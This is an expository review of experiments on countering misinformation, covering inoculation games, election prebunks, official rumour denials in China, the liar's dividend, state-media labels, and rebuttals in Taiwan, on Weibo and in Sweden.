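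In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game. They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true news from fake news from response bias, a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". When the true and fake items were comparable, neither game made players better at telling them apart, and players answered "false" more often to everything.

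Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could do more harm than good, because doubting the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood. For example, they say that people who reject sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines endanger themselves and others, while the main risk from people who believe 5G towers cause the disease is damage to the towers.

New experiments also failed to find a benefit. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that four research teams repeated the experiment by Basol and colleagues with more true tweets. In all four replications, the game again reduced belief in false tweets, but it reduced belief in true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount.

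In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) tested the game with Indian headlines and, for some participants, swapped the headlines shown before and after it. Overall, they found no significant change in discrimination or response bias. But players who saw the headlines in the order used by an earlier study answered "false" more often after the game. The extra "false" answers in some studies may therefore come partly from the choice of headlines for the second test, which weakens the case both for and against the game.

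Supporters of inoculation have replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical in general.

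This is strong evidence against the view that inoculation only breeds suspicion. But Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the supporters' own research group. If the group's false items carried unrealistically clear signs of falsehood, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind would not correct the error.

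The choice of test items can also create or hide a benefit. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* gives the example of a test in which the false tweets look believable and the true ones already look doubtful. Players who only became more suspicious would lower their ratings of the false tweets more than their ratings of the true ones, which started low, so the game would appear to improve their judgment. The paper also cites a study in which *Bad News* raised belief in true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false.

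Simchon and colleagues' results are compatible with the critics' if inoculation helps people with posts that clearly use the techniques they were taught, but not with news in general. Two other studies fit this reading. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a prebunk about accuracy helped people judge false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but not true statements or false ones that supported climate action. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people who learn about emotional manipulation notice it without being asked to look for it, and found that inoculation had only a limited effect.

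Adding feedback to the training may reduce the problem. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024) found that players of an inoculation game became better at telling true information from false when the game included exercises with feedback.

Inoculation also wears off. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, a five-day game improved people's ability to recognise misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. Reminders can make the effect of the game *Bad News* last up to 13 weeks, according to *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*.

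### Prebunking claims of election fraud

Unlike most of the games and videos, election prebunks often come from an authority that people have strong feelings about. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested election prebunks in the United States and Brazil, where Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro had made false claims of fraud and their supporters had stormed government buildings.

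The first experiment involved 3,772 Americans just before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read articles based on the "Rumor vs. Reality" website of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The articles described rumours about the voting process and explained the safeguards, such as the certification of voting machines. Each began with a warning that politically motivated groups were trying to confuse voters. A second group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims about the 2020 election, and a third read about subjects such as hiking.

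In February 2023, Carey and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,949 Brazilians. The prebunk used material from the Superior Electoral Court, which is responsible for election security. The other articles mostly quoted Bolsonaro allies who had accepted the result.

| | Unrelated articles | Prebunk from the authority | Statements by the losing side's allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who said Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 | 71.8% | 75.4% | 76.1% |
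| Republicans who said so | 32.5% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| Brazilians confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| The third of Brazilians who liked Bolsonaro most | 20.0% | 28.2% | 28.5% |

Both approaches worked, even among the people most inclined to believe in fraud. On the question of who had won, Republicans responded more to fellow Republicans than to the federal agency. The model by Radkani and colleagues would predict this, since those speakers had a motive to keep quiet. In Brazil, the prebunk did better than the statements by Bolsonaro's allies on most other measures. For instance, only the prebunk reduced people's estimates of how common fraud was.

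In the United States, the effects of the prebunk also seemed to last somewhat longer. In December, people who had read it still thought fraud had been less common in 2020 than the control group did, whereas most effects of the Republican statements were no longer detectable.

These prebunks were unusual because Carey and colleagues assumed that nearly all participants had already heard claims of fraud, and for ethical reasons did not show them any uncorrected ones afterwards. The experiments therefore show that facts about election security can reassure people who have heard the rumours, but not that the prebunk would protect people from a new rumour.

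### Whether the forewarning helps

According to inoculation theory, the forewarning puts people on their guard, which should make the refutation work better. Carey and colleagues tested this in January 2023 by giving some Americans the CISA articles with the forewarning and others the same articles without it.

The articles significantly improved five of six measures of confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud when they came without the forewarning, and none when they came with it. This is only limited evidence that the forewarning cancelled the benefit, because the two versions differed significantly from each other on only one of the six measures. The effects were also small with or without the forewarning. About 87% of people expressed confidence in the 2022 election whichever articles they read.

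Both versions of the prebunk clearly improved factual knowledge. Among people who read unrelated articles, 19.5% believed the false statements about elections, compared with 12.3% of those who read the prebunk with the forewarning and 10.6% of those who read it without. Among Republicans, the figures were 41.3%, 24.4% and 19.7%. The prebunk reduced Republicans' false beliefs significantly less when it included the forewarning, although Carey and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

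The forewarning thus gave no visible advantage and may have reduced the benefit among Republicans, but it did not remove it. Fogarty, one of the researchers, suggests a reason in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections*. People in a polarised setting can become more sceptical of a message when it warns that somebody may mislead them. A Republican who reads that "politically motivated groups" are confusing voters may well take this as an attack on Republicans.

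The shorter version could still count as an inoculation, because it presented rumours and refuted them. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* notes that encountering counterarguments can create threat, as a forewarning can. But inoculation may not work through threat. In the COVID-19 game, players' improvement was linked to what they had learned about persuasion, not to how threatened they felt.

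### People who distrust the authority

Carey and colleagues compared people by party, by their feelings about Trump or Bolsonaro, and by their earlier confidence in elections, but not by trust in CISA or in Brazil's electoral court. Low confidence in the vote count is the closest substitute, and people who had it often responded more than others did. That is encouraging, but part of the difference arises because the prebunk could not raise confidence that was already at the maximum. Before the first experiment, 46% of the Americans already had the highest possible confidence in the 2020 count.

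The articles also gave reasons for their claims, so a reader who distrusts CISA can still judge whether certifying voting machines sounds like a sensible safeguard. Participants who failed a question about an article had to read it again, which made sure they took in these reasons, but distrustful people outside an experiment can scroll past them.

Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) tested trust in an official source more directly in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*. They showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read a prebunk about common misleading strategies before the article, while others read a debunking after it. Half of these messages named the European Commission, where several of the researchers worked, as their source, and half named no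 source.

All the messages reduced belief in the article's claim, and naming the Commission made no significant difference on average. The effect of naming it did not depend significantly on people's trust in the European Union for prebunks, but it did for debunkings. Among people with little trust in the EU, a debunking that named the Commission reduced the article's credibility less than an anonymous one. This is a loss of effectiveness rather than backfire, because the comparison is with another debunking. The pattern was statistically significant only in Greece.

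These results are weak evidence that prebunks are safer than debunkings for a distrusted authority. Bruns and colleagues measured trust at the end of the experiment, and people who had read a debunking reported more trust in the EU than people who had read no message. The messages may therefore have changed the trust that was supposed to explain their effects. Also, 32% of the people who read a prebunk thought it was meant to manipulate them, compared with 26% of those who read a debunking.

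### Warning people about a story that is true

Unlike a debunking, a prebunk shows that the authority expected the claim, and a distrustful reader may wonder how it knew. A government that has hidden a failed water test knows which true story might come out, but it can only guess which false ones others will invent. Someone who already suspects a cover-up may therefore see a warning about "false rumours" about the water as an attempt to discredit the truth before anyone hears it.

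Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Ruth, who thinks the government mostly labels rumours that are true, gave the water story a 60% chance of being true and raised it to 75% when the government labelled it false. Suppose she also thinks the government would warn in advance about 30% of the true stories that embarrass it, because it can anticipate them, but only 10% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and a prebunk raises her belief in the story from 60% to 82%. A prebunk could therefore backfire more than a later label would, though only with readers as suspicious as Ruth.

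No experiment appears to have tested this directly. Bruns and colleagues came closest, because they named an official source and asked about trust, but every article they used was false. The official prebunks also covered subjects unlikely to arouse this suspicion, because people make claims of election fraud and vaccine danger year after year, and an authority needs no inside knowledge to expect them.

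A direct test would measure participants' trust in an authority, then have the authority warn a random half of them about a coming accusation. Later, some participants would see a true accusation and others a false one. If the warning made distrustful people believe the false accusation more, it would have backfired. If it made trusting people believe the true accusation less, the authority would have discredited a true story in advance.

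## Experiments in which a government denies a rumour or names a foreign hand

Fact-checkers, platforms and public agencies issued most of the warnings in the experiments so far, and they seldom had anything to hide about the claim in question. A government that denies a rumour about its own conduct benefits if people believe the denial, whether or not the denial is true. Experiments in China have tested how people react to such denials and what happens when one turns out to be false.

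### Rebutting a rumour without restoring trust

After a high-speed train collision in the Chinese city of Wenzhou, a rumour spread that a foreign victim's family had received 30 million euros in compensation, while the families of Chinese victims had received only 915,000 yuan each (about $145,000). The government replied that it had treated every victim the same.

In *A War of (Mis)Information*, Huang (2017) tested such rumours and official rebuttals of them in two surveys of Chinese internet users. The rumours lowered people's trust in the government and their support for the regime. The rebuttals generally reduced belief in the rumours but often did not restore trust. In the train case, as Huang recounts on the political science site Good Authority, the rumour made people more likely to think the government favours foreigners over its own citizens. The rebuttal made them doubt the claim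 about the 30 million euros but did not convince them that the government treats everyone equally.

Huang's explanation is that believers often treat a rumour as a warning about some larger problem, even if its details are false. Someone who suspects that officials favour foreigners loses one example when the compensation story is disproved, but can easily think of others. The rumour caused the loss of trust, and the rebuttal failed to repair it. The rebuttal would have counted as a success if the study had measured only belief in the 30 million euro claim.

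Trust did recover when the rebuttal gave detailed, vivid evidence that settled the matter, or when it came from a well-known person whom the public saw as independent of the government, such as an outspoken critic. The second result fits the prediction by Radkani and colleagues that debunking is most persuasive when observers are sure the debunker has a motive to keep quiet.

Huang doubts that governments can use either kind very often. Rumours tend to arise around events that are hard to document. For example, a rumour in China claimed that United Airlines had paid $140 million to a passenger who had been violently removed from a flight. Nobody could conclusively disprove the figure because the settlement was confidential. A critic who repeatedly defends the government also soon loses the reputation for independence that made the defence credible.

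### What makes an official denial credible

Real denials in China often lack the evidence that Huang found effective. *In Punishment We Trust* (Chen and Lu, 2024) analysed 2,938 posts from the official rumour-debunking account of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, between December 2019 and August 2022. The account mostly passed on other people's denials of rumours about COVID-19. Government bodies supplied 61% of the posts and media outlets 21%. More than half (55%) gave no evidence against the rumour, and 19% reported a punishment for spreading it. Punishments ranged from reprimands and account suspensions to detention. Police in Sichuan held one man for four days for making up a story about infected customers at a hotpot restaurant.

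Chen and Lu then asked 493 Chinese internet users to each rate the credibility of eight invented Weibo posts denying a rumour about new COVID-19 cases in the city of Lanzhou. Six features of the posts varied independently, so that Chen and Lu could estimate each one's effect on credibility.

| Feature of the denial | Change in credibility on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Reports a punishment for spreading the rumour | +0.54 |
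| Gives evidence against the rumour | +0.30 |
| Describes the rumour in detail | +0.25 |
| Has many likes, comments and reposts | +0.12 |
| Comes from local media instead of the local government | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Shows only comments that the account holder selected | −0.09 (not significant) |

Evidence helped, as Huang's results would suggest, but news of a punishment helped almost twice as much. Readers may assume that the police would not punish anyone without first checking the facts. That assumption is a good guide only if the police punish false rumours more often than true ones. In late 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a possible outbreak resembling SARS, and the police then reprimanded him for spreading rumours. If readers take punishment as a sign that a denial is accurate, it will make false denials more convincing as well as true ones.

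The ratings may also overstate how much punishment persuades people. Chen and Lu asked whether the denial was credible, not whether the rumour was true. People who have just read that the police punish rumour-mongers may prefer to say they believe the police.

### When the denied story proves true

Wang and Huang (2021), in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real*, studied how a false denial harms a government. According to Big Think's article *Study*, they divided participants in China into three groups. The first read a rumour about the government's car registration policy. The second also learned of the government's denial, and the third learned of events that proved the rumour true after the government had denied it.

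At first, people who saw the denial believed the rumour less than people who had read only the rumour. This is an example of the tainted truth effect, because the government had labelled true news as false. The effect reversed once people learned the truth. They believed the rumour more and the denial less, and became slightly less satisfied with how the government was handling car registration.

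Three weeks later, Wang and Huang showed the third group and a group of new participants another rumour and its denial. People who had seen the first denial discredited were much less likely than the new participants to believe the second. They were also less satisfied with the government.

A simple Bayesian reader would react the same way. Karim and Lena, the half-trusting readers in the earlier example, thought the government was equally likely to be honest or self-serving. If it denied a rumour that then proved true, they should lower the chance that it is honest from 50% to 17%. A denial that would previously have lowered their belief in a new rumour from 60% to 41% would then lower it only to 54%. With the labelling rates in that example, the government would need to be proved right on four denials in a row to regain the lost trust.

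Losing trust in this way is reasonable, and it may even help people judge the government's denials more accurately, because they have learned something real about them. The harm came earlier, when they believed a false denial.

Wang and Huang's follow-up compared returning participants with new recruits, and people who come back for a second survey may differ from those taking their first. It also had no group that saw the government's denial confirmed. The experiment therefore shows how much trust a government loses when its denial proves false, but not whether it gains any when a denial is confirmed.

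Exposing a government's false claim does not always reduce support for it. Xiang and Neo (2024), in *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, tested flattering official statistics rather than denials. In June 2021 they gave some of their 2,186 Chinese participants the official growth rate for 2016 (6.7%) and others the official figure for Beijing's air pollution in 2014. Some participants then read a correction. The correction on growth cited a lower estimate by economists and the findings of official inspectors who had denounced false growth data in the north-east.

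The growth figure raised support for the government by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. The correction then lowered support by only 2.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance, and left it about 4 points higher than among people who had seen neither message. But the correction also lowered people's ratings of how truthful official economic data is by 4.3 points. The results for air pollution were broadly similar.

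Xiang and Neo attribute this to the continued influence of corrected falsehoods. In the economic case, though, some of the remaining goodwill may have been reasonable, because an economy that grew more slowly than the government said was still growing, and the comparison group had read only general information about the economy. This explanation fits the pollution result less well, because the corrected figure was 15% worse than the official one.

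### Corrections that made other beliefs less accurate

The Chinese rebuttals lowered belief in the rumours they addressed, but health corrections in Brazil did not always do so. *The effects of corrective information about disease epidemics and outbreaks* (Carey, Chi and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered survey experiments on false beliefs about Zika and yellow fever, two mosquito-borne diseases. According to Newswise, the experiments took place in 2017, not long after the Zika epidemic, and in 2018, just after an unusually severe yellow fever outbreak.

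In both years, the Zika corrections failed to reduce the false beliefs they targeted and often made people's other beliefs about the disease less accurate, according to Dartmouth's *Lessons Learned From Addressing Myths About Zika and Yellow Fever Outbreaks* (2020). The second effect is a spillover in the sense used here. It is more worrying than the general doubt that Hoes and colleagues measured, because it came from specific corrections and affected knowledge about the same subject.

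Corrections about yellow fever worked better. Carey, Chi and colleagues describe it as the better-known threat, which may explain the difference. People who know little about a disease may take a correction to mean that much of what they have heard is unreliable, while people who know more can tell which belief it is about. The two diseases differ in other ways, so this is only a guess. Even the yellow fever corrections did not change people's support for mosquito control or their intention to protect themselves.

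The Zika result gives a health ministry reason to test a correction on a small sample before using it, and to ask that sample about true facts as well as the myth. The ministry also knows least about new diseases.

### Politicians who call a true story fake

Wang and Huang's results give governments a reason not to deny true stories. But a false denial damages trust only when the public learns the truth, and a politician in trouble may hope that most voters never will. Legal scholars Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for what public figures gain by dismissing true and damaging information as fake.

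*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured this gain in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The scandals involved four politicians, two from each party, none of whom was in office or running for it. Some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version emphasised how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

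When participants had read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21, pooled across the four experiments. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician when the politician did not respond, compared with 32% to 34% after a claim of misinformation. Blaming opponents also won some support from people in the other party, though less than from the politician's own side.

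It is less clear whether people believed the politicians. In the earlier experiments, belief in the scandal did not change significantly. In the last one, Schiff and colleagues asked more clearly whether the politician had really made the remark. When the politician did not respond, 44% thought so, compared with 35% or 36% when the politician claimed the story was misinformation. Voters may also reward a politician for seeming strong or for sharing their dislike of the press, so support could rise even among people who still believe the story.

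Claims of misinformation had no significant effect on trust in the media compared with silence. This is only somewhat reassuring, because trust had little room to fall. Only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups, depending on the experiment, said they trusted the media. In another experiment, trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. The experiments tested single statements, whereas some politicians attack the press every week.

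The same experiment included a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim of misinformation earned significantly more support than the apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but the plain denial did not earn significantly more than the apology. The difference between the claim and the plain denial could be due to chance, though, so much of the liar's dividend may be the ordinary benefit of denial.

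When participants had watched the scandal on video, claiming that the clip was a deepfake (a fake made with AI) generally did not raise support. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Between the first experiment and that one, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Realistic video generators have since become widely available, which makes false claims of forgery more plausible, so such claims may be more effective now than these experiments suggest.

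Schiff and colleagues measured support right after the denial, before participants could see independent proof that the story was true. This matches the first stage of Wang and Huang's experiment, in which the false denial also worked. An American version of the later stages would show whether voters hold an exposed lie against the politician who told it, or against the next one who calls a story fake.

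### Labels that name a foreign state

Governments and platforms can also respond to a claim by identifying who is behind it. YouTube labels some videos with a notice that a particular government funds the outlet in whole or in part. Nassetta and Gross (2020) point out that such a notice does not indicate whether the video is accurate, so any effect depends on what viewers already think of that government.

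The effect of a label depends on whether readers see it. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested the tags that Twitter used in 2022, which put the words "state-affiliated media" in small grey type under the account name. In May 2022, they showed 2,555 Americans tweets from state media outlets. Some participants saw tags naming China or Serbia, some saw a tag that named no country, and some saw a fact-check label in larger blue type under the tweet.

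| Label | Average accuracy rating of false tweets (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.92 |
| State media, China | 1.99 |
| State media, Serbia | 1.98 |
| State media, no country named | 1.92 |
| Fact-check | 1.73 |

The tags had no measurable effect. The experiment was large enough that its margin of error rules out an average reduction of more than about 0.03 points, compared with a reduction of 0.19 from the fact-check label. The tags also had no significant effect on belief in true tweets or on trust in the outlet. The results were similar whether the tag named China, which Americans generally view unfavourably, or Serbia, about which they are neutral.

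The most likely reason is that people overlooked the tags. Depending on the version, only 15% to 31% of participants correctly reported which type of label they had seen, although they passed attention checks and remembered the tweets well. Betzer and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found an effect with a red alert symbol, which is much harder to miss. Similarly, in an experiment with 1,200 American users, Facebook's labels on Russian and Chinese posts reduced engagement only among people who noticed them, according to Engadget's *Facebook’s ‘state-controlled media’ labels appear to reduce engagement*.

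Readers who do notice a tag may not take it as a warning. In a second experiment that Engadget describes, users reacted badly to posts labelled as Chinese or Russian state media but well to posts labelled as Canadian. Betzer and colleagues cite research by Tao and Horiuchi in which people rated posts as more accurate when a tag attributed them to the state media of a democracy. In Betzer and colleagues' own data, people who trusted state media rated false tweets as more accurate with a tag than without one. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating. If it holds, these readers would believe the tweet because they took the label for a recommendation, whereas Ruth believes a labelled rumour because she thinks the labeller is hiding the truth.

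*The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing* (2023) compares the sharing of 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts before and after Twitter labelled such accounts, and concludes that the labels discouraged sharing. The labels could have done this without changing anyone's beliefs, if people did not want to be seen sharing Chinese state media. A before-and-after comparison also cannot easily separate the effect of the labels from the effects of other changes at the time.

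However well it is designed, a source label applies equally to everything an outlet publishes, so it cannot help readers tell the outlet's true stories from its false ones. It can improve their judgment of a whole feed only if the labelled outlets are wrong more often than the others. When a hostile state mixes a few false stories into mostly accurate news, a label that people notice and heed will also make them believe the accurate stories less.

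### A rebuttal in Taiwan that raised support for independence

News of foreign interference might divide or unite a country. Tomz and Weeks found that Americans object less to foreign interference, including the spread of fake news, when it is meant to help their preferred candidate. Bauer and Wilson (2022), in *Reactions to China-linked Fake News*, argue that people in a more vulnerable place may put their country before their party. They tested this in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory.

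Taiwanese politics has two main camps. The Pan-Green camp, led by the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), leans towards independence, and the Pan-Blue camp, led by the Kuomintang (KMT), favours closer ties with China. In December 2019, when the DPP was in power, Bauer and Wilson divided 561 Taiwanese citizens into three groups. The first group read nothing. The second read a real rumour that the government planned to lease Taiping, an island in the South China Sea, to the United States as a military outpost. The third read the rumour followed by the foreign ministry's rebuttal. Neither text mentioned China. A former KMT legislator had posted early versions of the rumour.

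People who read the rebuttal were more in favour of independence than people in either of the other groups, and this was true of both Pan-Blue and Pan-Green supporters. It was the only result that survived a strict correction for testing many outcomes at once. Approval of the Chinese government also fell, though less clearly, since it was already very low. Bauer and Wilson conclude that participants suspected China of being behind the rumour without being told.

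The result supports that conclusion but does not prove it. The rumour and the rebuttal were about who controls Taiwanese territory, and reading about that could strengthen support for independence even in someone who never wondered where the rumour came from. A rebuttal of a rumour about pensions would be a better test. So would comparing the original rebuttal with a version that openly blamed China, which would show what naming a foreign power adds.

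The rebuttal was only moderately successful at correcting the rumour. It lowered the rumour's credibility, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and the average rating afterwards was still above 3 on a seven-point scale. It worked better on Pan-Blue than on Pan-Green supporters. A ministry under the DPP thus persuaded its opponents more than its own side, the opposite of what one would expect if partisans simply reject denials from a government they dislike. However, the numbers in each camp were small, and Bauer and Wilson warn against reading too much into the difference.

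People who read the rebuttal also approved of the DPP more than people who read only the rumour did. They approved of the KMT less, probably because a politician with KMT ties had spread the story. The effect on the KMT disappeared when Bauer and Wilson adjusted for differences between the groups. If it is real, a government can gain at its rivals' expense by rebutting a rumour that came from their side. Opposition voters who notice this would have a reason to suspect the next rebuttal, even if every rebuttal is accurate.

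Warning voters that a foreign power is meddling in an election could also make them distrust the result, an effect that Bauer and Wilson did not measure. The closest evidence comes from the American election prebunks, where a forewarning that mentioned politically motivated groups but no foreign state may have weakened the reassurance.

### What carries over between China and democracies

A false denial seems to have a similar immediate effect in both settings. It lowered belief in a true story in China, and also in the United States when Schiff and colleagues asked about belief most clearly. Unlike Ruth, people in both countries generally did not take the denial as confirmation.

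Exposing a false denial probably has different effects in China and the United States. China has few independent news organisations or fact-checkers who could catch the government in a false denial, and Wang and Huang think this makes each exposure more memorable. Americans often see journalists contradict politicians, so they may learn little from one more false denial. A free press also lets citizens find out whether a government's denials usually prove right, whereas a government that controls the press has no easy way to show that it is telling the truth.

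Chen and Lu note that the Chinese authorities use "rumour" for information that is unwelcome but not necessarily false. China Media Project's *The Vicious Cycle of Rumor in China* (2023) gives the example of the Changfeng Hospital fire in Beijing, which reporters began to cover only after a newspaper under the city's Communist Party committee had published an official bulletin. Until then, anyone who wanted to know about the fire had to rely on rumour. The article argues that such controls make rumours more valuable to the public. When a government uses the same word for false stories and embarrassing ones, its denials become weaker evidence that a story is false, so well-informed readers should learn little from them. The same would apply to a democratic government that used its labels in this way.

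In China, Huang found that Communist Party members believed rumours against the government almost as readily as other people did, whereas in democracies such beliefs usually follow party lines. An average from China is therefore weak evidence of how a democratic government's opponents would respond to its denials. The Taiwanese experiment is more relevant, and its results for the opposing camp were encouraging but uncertain.

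Chinese participants may also hesitate to criticise their government in a survey. If everyone inflates their satisfaction by the same amount, comparisons between randomly assigned groups are still valid. But people who have just read about a false denial have more criticism to hide than other participants, so the experiments may understate how much trust a government loses when its denial turns out to be false.

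The advice to give evidence is the easiest to apply elsewhere. Evidence made denials more credible in the experiments by Huang and by Chen and Lu, and explanations made fact-checks somewhat more trustworthy in the United States. Punishment, which raised credibility most in China, is a poor model for anyone who cares about accuracy, partly because it can stop people from talking about a rumour without persuading them that it is false. *Wedging and Chilling* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) found that official rebuttals on Weibo reduced the sharing of information, especially among dissenting users, but left their beliefs largely unchanged.

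## Official rebuttals and labels observed in the field

Zhang and Gao studied how Weibo users reacted to an official rebuttal. Unlike participants in an experiment, these users could not be sure that nobody would arrest them for their responses. The rebuttal followed a scandal over food at a private school in Chengdu, in south-western China. On 12 March 2019, parents posted photographs and videos of mouldy food from the canteen. Hundreds protested the next day, and the police used pepper spray and arrested twelve people, according to Dui Hua, a human rights organisation.

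On 17 March the local authorities announced that the photographs were fake and that they had detained three people for spreading them. China Daily's *3 parents detained over fake photos of bad food* (2019) gives the official account. Shen, Tang and Ren (2019), in *Authorities Allege School Food-Safety ‘Scandal’ Based on Fake Photos*, add that only one of 18 food samples, some mildewed noodles, had failed inspection, and that there was no way to verify that the photographs were fake.

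### A rebuttal on Weibo that reduced sharing

Zhang and Gao analysed 26,948 posts and comments about the school. A provincial newspaper's account published the rebuttal at 10:39 on Sunday 17 March, and many other accounts reported it from 11:00. Zhang and Gao used a regression discontinuity design, which compares posts from shortly before 11:00 with posts from shortly after. Public anger may rise or fall over a week for many reasons, but nothing else obvious would make it jump at 11:00 that day, so they attribute any jump then to the rebuttal.

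Zhang and Gao used machine learning to score the posts. A post got one point for each of four ways of spreading information: reposting, mentioning another account, adding a hashtag and urging people to pay attention. Other scores covered the writer's view of the incident, general political attitude and emotional tone. The margins of error in the table are calculated from the standard errors they report.

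| Score | Change at 11:00 | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading information (0 to 4) | −0.062 | ±0.039 |
| Siding with the government about the incident (−1 to 1) | +0.025 | ±0.069 |
| Dissident political attitude (−1 to 1) | −0.023 | ±0.086 |
| Emotional tone (−1 to 1) | +0.040 | ±0.049 |

Only the first change is statistically significant. Zhang and Gao describe it as a fall of almost 50% in efforts to spread information. The estimate shrinks to 0.024 when they double the period around the cutoff, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

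They also describe the fall as strongest among dissidents, but their figures don't establish this. The score dropped by 0.052 among dissidents and by 0.094 among everyone else, though the second estimate isn't significant because it rests on far fewer posts. Dissidents clearly shared less after the rebuttal, but it is unknown whether they reacted more than other users.

Zhang and Gao explain the fall by "wedging" and "chilling". On their account, moderates accept a rebuttal and critics reject it, which splits the movement. The critics then notice that opinion has moved away from them and keep quiet. In the data, the wording of dissidents' posts did move slightly further from that of the average post, and Zhang and Gao estimate that this distance made dissidents share less. But their calculation assumes that the rebuttal could reduce sharing only through this distance, which is hard to believe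 when the authorities had just announced three detentions.

The authorities also made concessions that day. Xie reports in *Chinese school principal sacked over claims mouldy food found in canteen* that the district mayor announced that the school's board had sacked the principal and that two local officials were under investigation. Some parents may have stopped posting because they had got part of what they wanted.

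Censorship could have contributed too. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reported that a video of the food had already disappeared from Weibo. Zhang and Gao reduced this problem by collecting posts as they appeared, but they could not collect posts that censors deleted first. Many of the later comments also appeared directly under posts containing the rebuttal, where people may write differently than they would under a parent's video.

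The study is fairly good evidence that the official response as a whole made people spread less information, but it can't separate the effect of the government's evidence from the effects of the detentions and the sacking.

### Why silence is not persuasion

The finding about belief is weaker because Zhang and Gao could only infer beliefs from posts. Their score for siding with the government also mixes belief with approval, so someone who accepted that the photographs were fake but still blamed officials for the state of the canteen could count as a critic.

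The later scores also leave out people who stopped posting. Suppose 70 critics and 30 government supporters are posting about the school. The rebuttal convinces 21 critics, who lose interest and leave, and 9 supporters leave because they consider the matter closed. Critics still make up 70% of those posting (49 of 70), so the average opinion looks unchanged even though 21 people changed their minds. The average could instead overstate the rebuttal's effect if people who doubted it pretended to accept it out of fear.

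The study rules out a large shift in the opinions that people were still willing to express. An official who looked only at reposts would have considered the rebuttal a great success, but nothing in the posts suggested that critics had changed their minds.

Punishment makes silence even harder to interpret. In December 2023, China Media Project described a rumour that students had gone missing from a school in Lanzhou. The police declared it false and detained two people, aged 18 and 19. Anyone in Lanzhou who still wondered about the students then had good reason not to ask, so the police could not judge from a lack of further questions whether people believed them. The silence could also mislead other citizens. Zhang and Gao suggest that people assume a rebuttal has convinced others and then hold back themselves. If so, a doubter may overestimate how many people accept the official story.

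Readers whose opinions did not change may have judged reasonably. If independent reporters could not establish whether the photographs were fake, readers had some reason to stay undecided.

### Sweden's social services and the word "disinformation"

A Swedish law known as LVU lets social services take children at risk into care even if their parents object. Protests against its use began in Sweden in the summer of 2021. Within months, the much more extreme claim that social services were kidnapping Muslim children was circulating in Sweden and abroad, often in Arabic.

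The Swedish Government's early rebuttal, *Disinformation campaign against Swedish public authorities regarding social services*, described a "misleading campaign" that falsely claimed the authorities were systematically abusing Muslim children and families. A later government announcement, *Government taking strong action against disinformation and rumour-spreading campaign*, cited the Psychological Defence Agency, the state body responsible for countering hostile influence campaigns. The agency considered the campaign one of the most serious in a long time and did not expect it to end soon.

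Ministers responded because people were threatening social workers and the government feared that children would go without the help they needed. It gave the National Board of Health and Welfare another 4 million kronor to counter the rumours in 2023, told the Psychological Defence Agency to work with other targeted countries, and proposed tougher penalties for threatening public officials. The minister for social services also said that Swedish law does not discriminate by religion and that social services do not kidnap children.

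The Psychological Defence Agency commissioned Magnus Ranstorp and Linda Ahlerup at the Swedish Defence University to study the LVU campaign. They examined open social media posts, mainly in Arabic and Swedish. The university's *LVU campaign highlights vulnerabilities in society* reports their finding that foreign actors had exploited a lack of trust between the authorities and some residents. Foreign commentators with millions of followers spread the story, as did people with links to violent Islamist groups. But Ahlerup says the protest movement "did not arise in a vacuum" and grew out of a long-standing concern.

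The finding that the campaign began in Sweden is more credible because the agency that paid for the study fights foreign influence, and so has an interest in emphasising the campaign's foreign side. Ahlerup concludes that countering disinformation has to go together with building confidence in the authorities.

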